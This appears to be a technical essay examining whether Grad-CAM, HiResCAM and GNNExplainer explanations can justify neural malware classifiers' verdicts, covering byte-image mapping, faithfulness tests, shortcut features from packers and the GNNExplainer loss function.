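# Can Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer justify a malware classifier's verdict?

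## What a malware classifier decides and what would justify its verdict

A malware classifier is a program that takes a file and returns a verdict, which is either malicious or benign or, in some systems, the name of a malware family (a group of related malicious programs). Many recent classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of labelled files, and they return no reason for the verdict. To get one, analysts run a second method on the trained network, which produces a post-hoc explanation, an account of the verdict made afterwards. Two widely used methods, Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer, both highlight part of the program. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap, which scores each region of an image made from the file's bytes. GNNExplainer scores the connections in a graph of the program's code, and the top-scoring ones form an explanatory subgraph.

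Suppose a company's scanner flags a file, and the heatmap is brightest near the end of a section named .UPX. Someone has to decide whether that supports blocking the file. Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025), in *Through the Static*, describe a highlight of this kind for a malware family (Expiro in their text, Elkern in a caption). The section name points to UPX, a common tool for compressing programs. They went to the marked place and found bytes more random than in the rest of the section, and just before them a repetition of the byte value FF. They took the repetition for a signature of the family, which may well be right. But plenty of legitimate software uses UPX too, and a run of identical bytes doesn't steal or encrypt anything. For another family, Vflooder, the bright area fell between two sections, where compilers normally leave filler. (These heatmaps came from HiResCAM, a relative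 of Grad-CAM, and most of them average over a whole family.)

Whether the bright patch is a reason to block the file depends on what the file contains there and what the network could have extracted from it.

### The file and two pictures of it

Windows programs use the Portable Executable format, which *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) describes. A file begins with a small DOS header, kept only for backward compatibility. The headers Windows needs to load the program come next, followed by a table of sections and the sections themselves. A section is a named stretch of the file. For example, .text holds compiled code, .rdata holds constants and text strings, and .idata lists the outside functions the program calls. Compilers reserve more room than a section needs, which leaves unused "slack" bytes between sections,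 and anyone can append more bytes after the last one. Section names are only conventions, and malware authors often rename .text or remove it.

A packer compresses or encrypts a program so that its code appears only when the program runs. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) describes the file on disk as a block of packed data and a routine that unpacks it. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) concludes that even advanced static tools, which inspect a file without running it, cannot reliably judge a packed file until someone unpacks or emulates it.

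That is slightly too strong. In *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues found that common packers leave traces of the original program, and that a classifier can learn to use these traces to separate malicious from benign packed files, even though they may be unrelated to behaviour. When the researchers encrypted whole programs with their own packer, the classifier could no longer tell malicious files from benign ones.

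Packing doesn't show that a file is malicious either. In *ViPER*, Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues (2026) examined 200,000 Windows programs and counted 76.20% of the malicious ones and 73.08% of the benign ones as packed. Their count includes installers, which probably raises the benign figure but doesn't change the conclusion.

Image classifiers need the file as a picture. A byte image turns each byte, a number from 0 to 255, into the brightness of one pixel and fills the picture row by row. In *An analysis of different xAI methods for explaining malware image classifications*, de Jonge (2026) chose the width by file size and then resized every picture to 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, each pixel represents about 21 bytes of a one-megabyte file. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2022) point out in *SeqNet* that an instruction at the end of a row breaks in two, and that resizing blends unrelated bytes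 that are in adjacent rows but far apart in the file.

A control flow graph instead keeps the program's logic. Its nodes are blocks of instructions that run straight through, and its edges are the possible jumps between blocks. A block that ends in a test, such as whether a file is a document, has two outgoing edges, and a loop over all files on a disk forms a cycle. Building the graph requires disassembly, which translates the bytes back into instructions, so the graph of a packed file covers little more than the unpacking routine.

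### How the two kinds of network work

A convolutional network processes an image through small filters. A filter is a grid of learned weights, say 3 × 3, that slides over the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The results form a feature map, a new grid with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) explains that each neuron receives input only from a local neighbourhood of the previous layer. These neighbourhoods overlap and combine across layers, so a neuron in a late layer depends on a large patch of the original image. Early layers respond to texture and later ones to larger arrangements. The final layers turn the last feature maps into one score per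 class, and the class with the highest score is the verdict. In Brosolo and colleagues' networks, the last maps were only 7 × 7 cells, which limits the detail of any heatmap built on them.

A graph neural network starts with a vector of numbers for each node, for example counts of the instruction types in that block. It then passes messages: every node collects the vectors of its neighbours, combines them with its own and gets a new vector. One simple version of the update is

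$$h_v^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{(t)} \cdot \mathrm{mean}\{h_u^{(t)} : u = v \text{ or } u \text{ is a neighbour of } v\}\right)$$

where $h_v^{(t)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $t$ rounds, $W^{(t)}$ is a matrix of learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After three rounds a node's vector reflects blocks up to three jumps away. Then comes pooling, which merges all node vectors into one vector for the whole program, and a last layer converts that vector into class probabilities. The malware classifier in *Explainable Malware Detection through Integrated Graph Reduction and Learning Techniques* (2024) has this shape: three graph-convolution layers, an average over all nodes, and an output layer.

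Because pooling averages the vectors of all blocks, a classifier's verdict may depend little on the malicious code. In a program of 5,000 blocks, a malicious routine of 20 blocks supplies 0.4% of the vectors in the average. Training can make those vectors large enough to matter, but nothing guarantees that it did.

### Four claims that a highlight seems to prove

People tend to read four different claims into the same bright patch:

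- The classifier used this region.
- The region does something malicious.
- The classifier's reason will hold on new files.
- The file is malicious.

Iadarola, Martinelli and Mercaldo ran Grad-CAM on a classifier of six Android malware families with an accuracy of 0.98. For a file of the FakeInstaller family, the map highlighted a grey band in the lower part of the image. They describe such areas as the most important for the classification, which is a claim about the classifier. They also make a claim about the malware, reasoning that because files of one family share code, the map shows the area "symptomatic of a malicious behaviour", and that this provides trustworthiness. The shared code may be malicious, but it could equally be a library or a packer's routine that the whole family carries, and the heatmap would look the same. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM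 and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) contains much the same inference. It reports that highlights in earlier work often align with meaningful parts of the file, and counts this as increasing trust in the model.

Each claim can be true while the next one is false. For example, a network can use a section that isn't evidence of malice. de Jonge trained a network to sort files into 14 classes and averaged the Grad-CAM scores by section. Among Windows programs, .eh_frame scored 0.685, close behind .rdata, while .text, which holds the code, scored 0.389. When de Jonge blacked out the three top-ranked sections for each family, accuracy fell from 99.93% to below 50%, so the network depended on the highlighted sections, at least as a group. But .eh_frame holds exception-handling records that the compiler generates automatically. These records reflect the tools used to build a program and don't show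 what the program does.

Whether such a feature is irrelevant depends on the verdict, though. A compiler's traces are no evidence that a file is malicious, but they could be fair evidence of who built it, and so of its family. Similarly, *The Road Less Traveled* (2025) notes that human analysts also pay close attention to a file's header, because it can hold information specific to a sample or a family.

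Suppose the highlight falls on a ransom note stored in .rdata. The note is part of the extortion, so the region is malicious by any reasonable standard. But if the malware's author rewords the note or packs the next version, the pattern that the classifier learned is gone. Learned patterns can fail badly on new files. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on files that they had packed themselves with a range of packers, and it missed 41.98% of the malicious packed files from the wild. When they left one packer at a time out of training, the false alarm rate reached 47.49% for PECompact and 83.06% for kkrunchy. Near-perfect test scores don't rule out such failures, and Vitale, Caballero and colleagues observe that the field still doesn't understand how far those scores depend on the dataset.

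A reason for a verdict can also hold up well on new files and still be wrong about a particular file. For example, a pattern might occur in 99% of malicious files and 1% of benign ones, year after year. If one file in a thousand is malicious, then among 100,000 files, a classifier that flags files with this pattern correctly flags 99 and falsely flags 999. Only about 9% of the flagged files are malicious.

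The converse matters just as much, because a verdict can be correct for a bad reason. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh Windows 10 installation, packed them with Themida, a commercial packer, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs a file past many antivirus engines. More than ten engines flagged 564 of them. These were Microsoft's own system programs, so the engines were evidently responding to the packer. Give the same engines a real piece of malware packed with Themida and they'll be right, for the reason that made them wrong 564 times. (A feature like this, which goes with the label in the training data but has nothing to do with malicious behaviour, is a shortcut.)

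Most real verdicts are probably less clear-cut than that. Perasso and colleagues applied a different attribution method to MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes, on 210 malicious and 210 benign files. In the malicious files, the code section received about 51% of the total attribution (measured as squared magnitude), slack bytes 9% and the obsolete DOS header 7%. In the benign files, slack bytes received 26%. The classifier can therefore rely on both code and empty space for the same verdict.

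The share of relevant features can be much lower. In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) manually assessed the features that mattered most to classifiers that use tables of file properties. They attributed 85–90% of these features to packing, metadata and stray strings, and at most 10–15% to malicious behaviour. When a classifier relies on both relevant and irrelevant features, we need to know whether its verdict would hold on the relevant ones alone, which a highlight by itself doesn't show.

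### Faithfulness, plausibility, stability

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier actually used. It bears only on the claim that the classifier used a given region. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies unchanged to malware classifiers. They treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and that claim needs testing. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation loses something by simplifying the computation it describes. Nobody can observe a model's true reasoning directly, so every test is a proxy that rests on assumptions. A 2026 thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Bhavikatti (2026) compared ways of turning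 malware into images in *A Comparative Analysis of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM* and found no direct correlation between a classifier's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations.

Plausibility is how far an explanation looks right to an expert, whether or not it is faithful. A broken explainer that marks .text in every file would look right to analysts, because they expect malice in code, but it would be wrong about every classifier that depends on headers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because it measures plausibility.

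By that standard, the well-known check of comparing an explanation with malicious code located by hand proves less than it seems to. Xu and colleagues did this for four randomly chosen files, using Grad-CAM maps of their classifier, which reads the bytes as one long sequence rather than as an image. The peaks lay close to the malicious code, which is encouraging evidence of plausibility. But the comparison used only the key part of each map, and the whole maps contained a lot of noise and often put great weight on the header.

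The expert's opinion can still be useful. An analyst who reads the highlighted code and finds a routine that records keystrokes has good evidence that the region does something malicious. But the evidence is the routine itself, and it would be just as good if the analyst had found it by accident.

An explanation is stable if it changes little when nothing relevant has changed. Warnecke and colleagues run the method twice on the same file, take the $k$ top-ranked features from each run, $T_i$ and $T_j$, and require the overlap $|T_i \cap T_j|/k$ to stay close to 1. *UNAD+* (2026), a paper on detecting network attacks, also requires explanations to stay broadly the same when the input changes slightly. An unstable explanation undermines the claim that the classifier used this region, because the explanation changed between runs while the classifier did not. Stability is only weak evidence that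 an explanation is correct, since the broken explainer that always marks .text is also perfectly stable.

An unstable explanation can still be a useful warning sign. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) describes a system for sorting memory-forensics alerts that routes a file differently when the explanation of its verdict is unstable. The paper also cautions against reading post-hoc explanations as causal proof, and makes the use of stability conditional on further tests, such as deleting the highlighted features.

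### Who needs the justification

An analyst triaging alerts mostly wants to know quickly whether a file is malicious. Saqib, Mahdavifar and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Explainable AI for Malware Hunting*, describe the usual order of work: look the file up in a service such as VirusTotal, inspect it without running it, then run it in a sealed environment and watch what it does. They separate low-level explanations, which name characteristics of the file, from high-level ones, which name malicious activities. A highlight from Grad-CAM or GNNExplainer is low-level at best. It can show the analyst where to start reading. A wrong highlight wastes some time if the analyst still does the reading, but closing the alert because the highlight looked convincing is a more serious mistake.

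By contrast, the developer of a legitimate program that a scanner has flagged would benefit from a faithful account of what triggered the alarm, because the developer could then change it, perhaps by dropping a packer. That account may be hard to get, since Grad-CAM needs access to the network's internals, which the vendor holds. Even proof that the verdict rested on a harmless region would only remove the vendor's reason for flagging the program. The developer would still have to show by other means, such as the source code, that the program is benign.

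A team deciding whether to deploy a classifier needs to know whether its reasons will hold on next year's files, which matters more to the team than any single file. To find out, it needs explanations of many verdicts, including wrong ones, and tests on data unlike the training set. The decision is still mostly hypothetical for byte-image classifiers, because de Jonge writes that they see practically no real-world use. Whatever the type of classifier, the team will probably find problems. Warnecke and colleagues examined four deep-learning security systems and found that features unrelated to security contributed strongly to the predictions of all four.

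## Making a Grad-CAM heatmap of a program and tracing it back to the file

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method for photographs, designed to find the part of a picture that supports a label such as "tiger cat" without retraining the network. Malware researchers apply the method unchanged to byte images. Speed is part of its appeal. De Jonge computed Grad-CAM maps for about 1,500 files in 35 seconds, while LIME and SHAP, which rerun the network on a hundred or more altered copies of each image, took about half an hour each.

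### From feature maps to a heatmap

Grad-CAM adds together the feature maps of one convolutional layer, after weighting each one by how strongly it raises the score of a chosen class:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$ of one convolutional layer.
2. Pick a class $c$ and take its score $y^c$, the raw number that the network computes before it converts scores into probabilities.
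3. Compute the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$ for every cell. This is the rate at which the score would change if the value in row $i$, column $j$ of map $k$ rose slightly.
4. Average the gradient over all $Z$ cells of each map, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

5. Multiply each map by its weight, add up the results and replace negative values with zero:

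$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and show it as colour.

If the layer's maps have 7 × 7 cells, step 5 produces 49 numbers. Enlarging them to a heatmap of 224 × 224 pixels adds no information. The heatmap has rounded blobs and soft edges because the enlargement fills in smooth transitions between neighbouring cells.

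Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values to show only what supports the class. They tested this choice by drawing boxes around objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Without the ReLU, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. Taking the largest gradient in step 4 instead of the average made little difference (59.96%). Part of the evidence for the formula is therefore that it outlines objects well. This evidence doesn't apply to byte images, because they contain no objects to draw boxes around.

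Selvaraju and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM's faithfulness. They covered one patch at a time in 2,510 photographs, recorded how much the score changed, and compared these changes with the heatmap. The rank correlation was weak, at 0.254 (1 would be perfect agreement), but three other methods scored lower, between 0.168 and 0.220.

### Layer, class and colour scale

Most users apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer. Its maps respond to larger and more meaningful patterns than earlier ones and still preserve information about position. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers. However, the last layer's grid is coarse. In one of their tests the method missed some bicycles, which they attributed to the bicycles being thin and the map having only 14 × 14 cells. Almost everything of interest in a byte image is also thin. For example,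 a routine of 1,000 bytes is a line one pixel high in a picture 1,024 pixels wide.

An earlier layer would give smaller cells. But the rest of the network can use the same pattern differently depending on where it appears, and the averaging in step 4 hides this. There is more room for such differences in layers further from the output. De Jonge used only the final layer and lists the untested alternatives among the study's limits.

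Grad-CAM is usually run for the class in the verdict, but it will produce a map for any class, including one the network has practically ruled out. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network labelled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The maps for the dog's breed and for "tiger cat" still outlined the animals, although both probabilities had fallen below one in a quadrillion. They reasonably count this as robustness, but it is also a warning for analysts, because a map for the Mirai family (malware that takes over cameras and routers) can look just as definite on a file the network confidently called benign. A heatmap should therefore always come with the name of the class and its probability.

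When a classifier has separate scores for "malicious" and "benign", its verdict depends on the difference between them, but Grad-CAM normally explains only one. A region that adds 3 to the malicious score and 5 to the benign score will be bright in the map for "malicious", although it pushes the verdict towards "benign". The formula works for any output that has a gradient, so the user can apply it to the difference instead. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a variant that reverses the sign of the gradient and highlights regions whose removal would make the network more confident. On a flagged file, those regions contain the evidence for a benign verdict.

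Most software divides each map by its own maximum, so the strongest cell is always fully red. Two maps can look identical even if the strongest cell adds 8 to one file's score and 0.08 to the other's. Colours are therefore comparable only within a map, and comparing files requires keeping the raw numbers.

All of these settings affect how to read the early work on malware. De Jonge counts Iadarola and colleagues among the first to combine malware images with a gradient-based explanation, which they did to reduce the amount of code an analyst has to read. They inspected their maps by eye, treating dark blue as unimportant and green and yellow as important. One of their examples is a file from the Airpush family whose image has a grey area much like the one in their FakeInstaller file. The FakeInstaller map was bright over the grey area, while the Airpush map was bright at the top of the image,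 which they took to be the area that distinguishes Airpush.

That may be right, but the two maps explain different classes, and a dark area can mean either no influence or a negative one. So the maps don't rule out that the network used the grey area in the Airpush file. The article leaves analysis of the highlighted code to future research, so it remains unclear what the top of that image contained.

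### When the hottest cell counts against the class

The averaging in step 4 can go badly wrong even when the user makes sensible choices. Take a layer with two feature maps of 2 × 2 cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and suppose the gradients of the class score are

$$G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

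The gradients average 1 in both maps, so both weights are 1 and Grad-CAM simply adds the maps:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top-left cell is the hottest, but its own gradient is −1, so its value of 4 contributes 4 × (−1) = −4. The bottom-right cell contributes 2 × 4 = +8. An analyst who traced the hottest cell back to the file would be reading a part that counted against the verdict.

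Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed a repair. HiResCAM skips the average and multiplies every cell by its own gradient:

$$L^c_{\mathrm{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

where $\odot$ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example this gives −4 in the top-left cell and +8 in the bottom-right, and only the +8 survives once the negative values are gone.

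HiResCAM is exact when a single linear layer follows the last feature maps. The score is then a weighted sum of all the cells in those maps plus a constant, and the gradient at each cell is that cell's weight. The products in HiResCAM are therefore the same terms that the network adds up, and before the ReLU, the cells of the heatmap sum to the score minus the constant. This proof doesn't work for networks that end in two or more linear layers, and Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for either method in that case. Brosolo and colleagues describe HiResCAM as faithful without mentioning this condition, although two of their six networks derive from VGG16, which in its standard form ends in three linear layers.

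Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same heatmap for many modern networks. ResNets, including the ResNet-18 that de Jonge used, average each of the last feature maps into one number (global average pooling) and then apply one linear layer. Every cell of a map therefore has the same gradient, which is the map's weight in the linear layer divided by the number of cells. Grad-CAM averages these gradients, but since they are identical, the average equals each of them. This holds only for the maps that go directly into the pooling step.

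The same fact raises a question about a result from Brosolo and colleagues. They report that HiResCAM beat Grad-CAM when they used heatmaps to mask another classifier's training images. The masked images they show come from the heatmaps of an EfficientNetB0 and a DenseNet121, which in their standard form both end in global average pooling and one linear layer. Either these versions had different final layers, or HiResCAM's advantage came from something other than its formula.

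To see how far the methods can diverge, Draelos and Carin removed the pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 and trained both on photographs of 20 kinds of object. For every kind, the Grad-CAM maps deviated from the exact contributions. They then showed 250 pairs of maps to paid workers, who didn't know which method had produced each map. For most kinds of object, the workers judged the Grad-CAM highlight to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the object, so Grad-CAM was more plausible than HiResCAM despite being less faithful. With sofas, 80% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM on focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM.

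### Heat in a region that cannot affect the verdict

Step 4 gives each feature map a single weight, so Grad-CAM can also colour cells that the rest of the network doesn't use. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) demonstrates this with a network built for the purpose. An extended abstract appeared in 2025 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

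They used a modified VGG16 whose last feature maps have 14 × 14 cells. In the first linear layer, they set all weights attached to the bottom nine rows of cells to zero and kept them at zero during training. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24%, cannot influence the output. The correct label was still among the network's top five predictions for 87.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this restriction.

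For the test, they made 100 images by joining two photographs of the same kind of animal, one in the part that the network uses and one in the dead zone. They used an image generator to make 100 more, with two animals stacked on top of each other. They scored each heatmap by dividing its size in the dead zone by its total size, measuring size as the square root of the sum of the squared values. A faithful map would score 0. Grad-CAM averaged 0.227 on the joined photographs and 0.216 on the generated images, and six related methods scored between 0.185 and 0.558. HiResCAM scored exactly 0.

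A picture of uniform brightness would score about 0.49, the square root of 0.24, so Grad-CAM does much better than no information. But its heatmaps still often showed colour in the dead zone, and a viewer would have had no way to tell that the colour meant nothing.

The theoretical part of the paper explains where this heat comes from. It considers a small network with $V$ filters, a pooling step and one linear layer, in which the weights for the lower half of the maps are zero and all other weights are random, as they are before training. Grad-CAM's weight for each map is then an average of random numbers from the upper half. It is as likely to be positive as negative and has no connection to what the lower half contains. At a cell in the lower half, Grad-CAM multiplies these weights by the cell's values and adds up the products, and the sum is also equally likely to be positive or negative.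 The ReLU turns the negative sums into zero and keeps the positive ones, so the average is above zero. With more than 20 filters, the expected heat at cell $(i,j)$ is at least

$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert \mathbf{m} \rVert_2$$

Here $\mathbf{m}$ is the patch of the image under that cell, $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the sizes of the maps before and after pooling, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the random weights. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and it grows with the patch's brightness. In a byte image, this dependence on brightness would favour packed data over zero padding, regardless of what the network used to reach its verdict.

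The theorem covers only untrained networks with one linear layer, which is why the experiment matters. The problem can arise in malware classifiers whose final layers learn a separate weight for each position. It doesn't arise with global average pooling, which gives every cell of a map the same weight, so no cell can be disconnected while others in the same map remain in use. In a real malware classifier, training could leave the separate weights close to zero at positions where most files contain only padding, although nobody would set them to zero deliberately.

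HiResCAM also had a defect in this experiment, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no influence on the output. The pixels in between influenced it through cells higher up. A dark area in a HiResCAM map therefore doesn't prove that the network ignored that part of the image.

### From a cell to byte offsets

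To find the bytes behind a pixel, one reverses the steps that made the byte image. In an image $W$ pixels wide, the pixel in row $y$ and column $x$, counting from zero, is the byte at offset

$$\text{offset} = y \cdot W + x$$

A file of 1,048,576 bytes fills an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. If the heatmap has 7 × 7 cells, each cell is about 146 pixels wide and high and covers about 21,000 bytes. The middle cell spans rows 439 to 584 and columns 439 to 584. Its first byte is at offset 439 × 1,024 + 439 = 449,975, and its last is at 584 × 1,024 + 584 = 598,600.

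The cell's 21,000 bytes are split into 146 separate strips in the file. Each strip is 146 bytes from one row of the image, with a gap of 878 bytes before the next strip. The strips are spread over almost 150,000 bytes of the file, and six-sevenths of the bytes in that range belong to other cells.

A finer map helps, but the strips remain:

| Cells in the map | Bytes per cell | Strips per cell | Range of the file they spread over |
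|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 21,400 | 146 | 150,000 bytes |
| 14 × 14 | 5,350 | 73 | 75,000 bytes |
| 28 × 28 | 1,340 | 37 | 37,000 bytes |
| 56 × 56 | 330 | 18 | 19,000 bytes |

The shape of a cell doesn't match the way a program is laid out. A 2,000-byte routine fills about two rows of the image, so it crosses all seven cells in one row of the map and makes up less than 1.4% of each. If only one of those seven cells is hot, the routine as a whole is unlikely to be the reason. A network that takes the bytes as one long sequence, like the one by Xu and colleagues, avoids this problem because each of its cells covers a continuous stretch of the file.

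### What resizing and the receptive field add

The offsets above assume that the network receives the full image, but most networks receive a reduced copy, in which one pixel replaces a block of about 21 bytes. The resizing method determines how many of those bytes affect the pixel. *Why Does Aggressive Resizing Preserve Malware Image Classification Performance?* (Mitu, 2026) describes the common options. Nearest-neighbour resizing keeps one byte from each block, so more than 95% of the file never reaches the network. Basic bilinear resizing blends the four nearest pixels and leaves out about 80%. Some image libraries average over the whole block first, so every byte contributes a little. When software lays the heatmap over the original image, it colours the discarded bytes along with the rest.

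The discarded detail may matter little for classification. Mitu trained a separate ResNet-18 at each of 13 image sizes, using the unpacked files from 14 classes, and accuracy stayed above 0.99 down to 8 × 8 pixels. At that size, one pixel represents about 16,000 bytes of a one-megabyte file and no instruction is left intact, so coarse features are enough to tell these classes apart.

Mitu also tested the network trained at 224 × 224 on images that had been reduced and then enlarged again. With images reduced to 48 × 48, accuracy was only about 0.4 for nearest-neighbour resizing and close to chance for bilinear. The full-size network evidently depends on more than coarse features, though the experiment doesn't show which finer details it uses.

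Even without resizing, a cell's value depends on more than the pixels underneath it. In the last layer of a ResNet-18, a cell's receptive field (the patch of pixels that can influence it) is 435 pixels on each side, wider than the whole 224-pixel image. Pixels near the centre of that patch usually have the most influence, so a hot cell suggests a location but doesn't show where the influential region ends.

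In the masked VGG16, the nine disconnected rows of cells lie over the bottom 144 pixel rows of the image, yet 90 of those pixel rows still influenced the output through the cells above. In a one-megabyte file, 90 of 224 pixel rows correspond to about 420,000 bytes. HiResCAM's guarantee therefore covers the exact contribution of each cell, but not exactly which bytes gave the cell its value.

### From rows to file sections

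Analysts think in file sections, so de Jonge converted heatmaps into section scores. The procedure enlarges the map to the original size of the byte image and averages the heat across each row, giving a value $a_r$ for row $r$. A section that starts at offset $o$ and has $s$ bytes occupies the rows from

$$\left\lfloor \frac{o}{W} \right\rfloor \quad \text{to} \quad \left\lfloor \frac{o+s}{W} \right\rfloor$$

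and its score is the mean of $a_r$ over those rows. Averaging across the row makes sense, since any section longer than a few rows fills the full width anyway.

Suppose .rdata starts at offset 614,400 in the one-megabyte file and is 81,920 bytes long, so it occupies rows 600 to 680 of the image. The next section, .eh_frame, starts at 696,320 and is 4,096 bytes long, so it occupies rows 680 to 684. Both sections lie within the fifth row of the 7 × 7 map. After the usual smooth enlargement, each gets about five-sixths of its score from that row's seven cells. If .rdata is hot, .eh_frame will be hot too, whether or not the network used it.

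de Jonge acknowledges that heat bleeds between rows and that small sections on the same row merge. The published scores suggest that the effect could be large. The table lists them in the order in which the GNU linker, a common tool for assembling programs, places these sections by default:

| Section | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| .text | 0.389 | 0.244 |
| .data | 0.634 | 0.532 |
| .rdata | 0.692 | 0.619 |
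| .eh_frame | 0.685 | 0.357 |
| .edata | 0.628 | 0.199 |
| .idata | 0.527 | 0.246 |
| .CRT | 0.417 | 0.245 |
| .tls | 0.389 | 0.247 |
| .reloc | 0.385 | 0.261 |

The Grad-CAM scores rise to a single peak and then fall steadily, as one broad warm band around .rdata would produce. LIME, which scores irregular segments of the image instead of cells in a coarse grid, gives .eh_frame little more than half the score of .rdata. The single band is only a suspicion, because some files may not follow the default order and the scores are averages over many programs. But it weakens the inference that the network relied on .eh_frame, and thus on traces of the compiler. De Jonge masked the three top-ranked sections together, which can't show whether the network relied on .eh_frame because .rdata is one of the three.

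The score of .bss in Linux programs is also odd. It was 0.528, slightly higher than that of .text, but .bss only reserves memory for the running program and takes up no space in the file, so the bytes that produced the score were not in .bss.

A hot region over a code section needs to be compared with what chance would produce. Mitu used simple decision trees instead of a neural network and traced the most informative pixels of 4 × 4 images back to the files. Two of the pixel positions fell in executable code every time, but Mitu warns that code may simply tend to be at those relative positions in a file. If the .text section fills 60% of a program, a cell chosen at random will land in it about 60% of the time.

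### What the resolution allows one to say

Each row of a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map covers a seventh of the file, whatever the file's size. That is about 150,000 bytes for a one-megabyte program and 1.5 million for a ten-megabyte program.

With a ResNet-18 and the raw values of the map, an analyst can say which cell contributed most to the score for a named family, and can give the range of offsets under that cell and the sections that overlap it. If one section takes up a third of the file and is hot throughout while the rest of the file is cold, the analyst can also reasonably say that most of the heat lies over that section. If the network ends in several linear layers, even the claim about which cell contributed most is only an estimate.

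The map can't single out a function, a text string or an imported name, and it can't separate a section much smaller than a seventh of the file from its neighbours. If an analyst finds a ransom note under the hottest cell, the other 20,000 bytes under that cell could equally have produced the heat.

By this standard, some of the readings by Brosolo and colleagues are more precise than their maps. They traced the heat near the end of the .UPX section to a run of FF bytes, but even a map of 14 × 14 cells, the usual size for a VGG16, is normally too coarse to single out such a run. Their reading of the bright area between two sections in the Vtflooder family has the same problem. With the usual alignment, the filler between two sections is less than 512 bytes long. In any file above about ten kilobytes, a cell that covers the filler also covers parts of the sections on either side.

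## Making a GNNExplainer subgraph of a program's control flow

The blocks of a control flow graph have known addresses, so an analyst can go straight from a highlighted edge to the instructions at both ends. GNNExplainer highlights edges by searching for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the network's verdict. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) developed the method in *GNNExplainer* on molecules, Reddit discussions and artificial graphs. Their explainer handled fewer than 100 nodes at a time, whereas a program can easily have thousands of blocks.

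### From a search to a loss function

Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the subgraph $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the network's output $Y$:

$$\max_{G_S}\; MI(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S)$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty. It is zero when the network gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when all classes are equally likely. $H(Y)$ is constant because the trained network doesn't change, so the search minimises the other term, which is the uncertainty that remains when the network receives only $G_S$.

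A subgraph that the network confidently labels "benign" also has low entropy, so low entropy doesn't guarantee the right verdict. To explain why the network chose a particular class $y$, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with the cross-entropy $-\log P(Y=y \mid G_S)$, which is low only when the network gives that class a high probability.

Trying every subgraph is impossible, because a graph with $m$ edges has $2^m$ of them. GNNExplainer instead gives each edge a weight $\omega_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which dims the message that travels along it. The weight comes from a learnable number $M_{ij}$ through the sigmoid function, $\omega_{ij} = \sigma(M_{ij})$. With the usual penalties, the loss is

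$$-\log P\left(Y=y \mid A \odot \sigma(M),\, X\right) + \alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} + \beta\, H(\omega)$$

where $A$ is the matrix of edges and $X$ contains the node features. The $\alpha$ term penalises large subgraphs. The $\beta$ term is the average entropy of the weights, which is highest at 0.5, so it pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. Strictly speaking, replacing whole subgraphs with one dimmed graph requires a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the method usually finds good explanations anyway.

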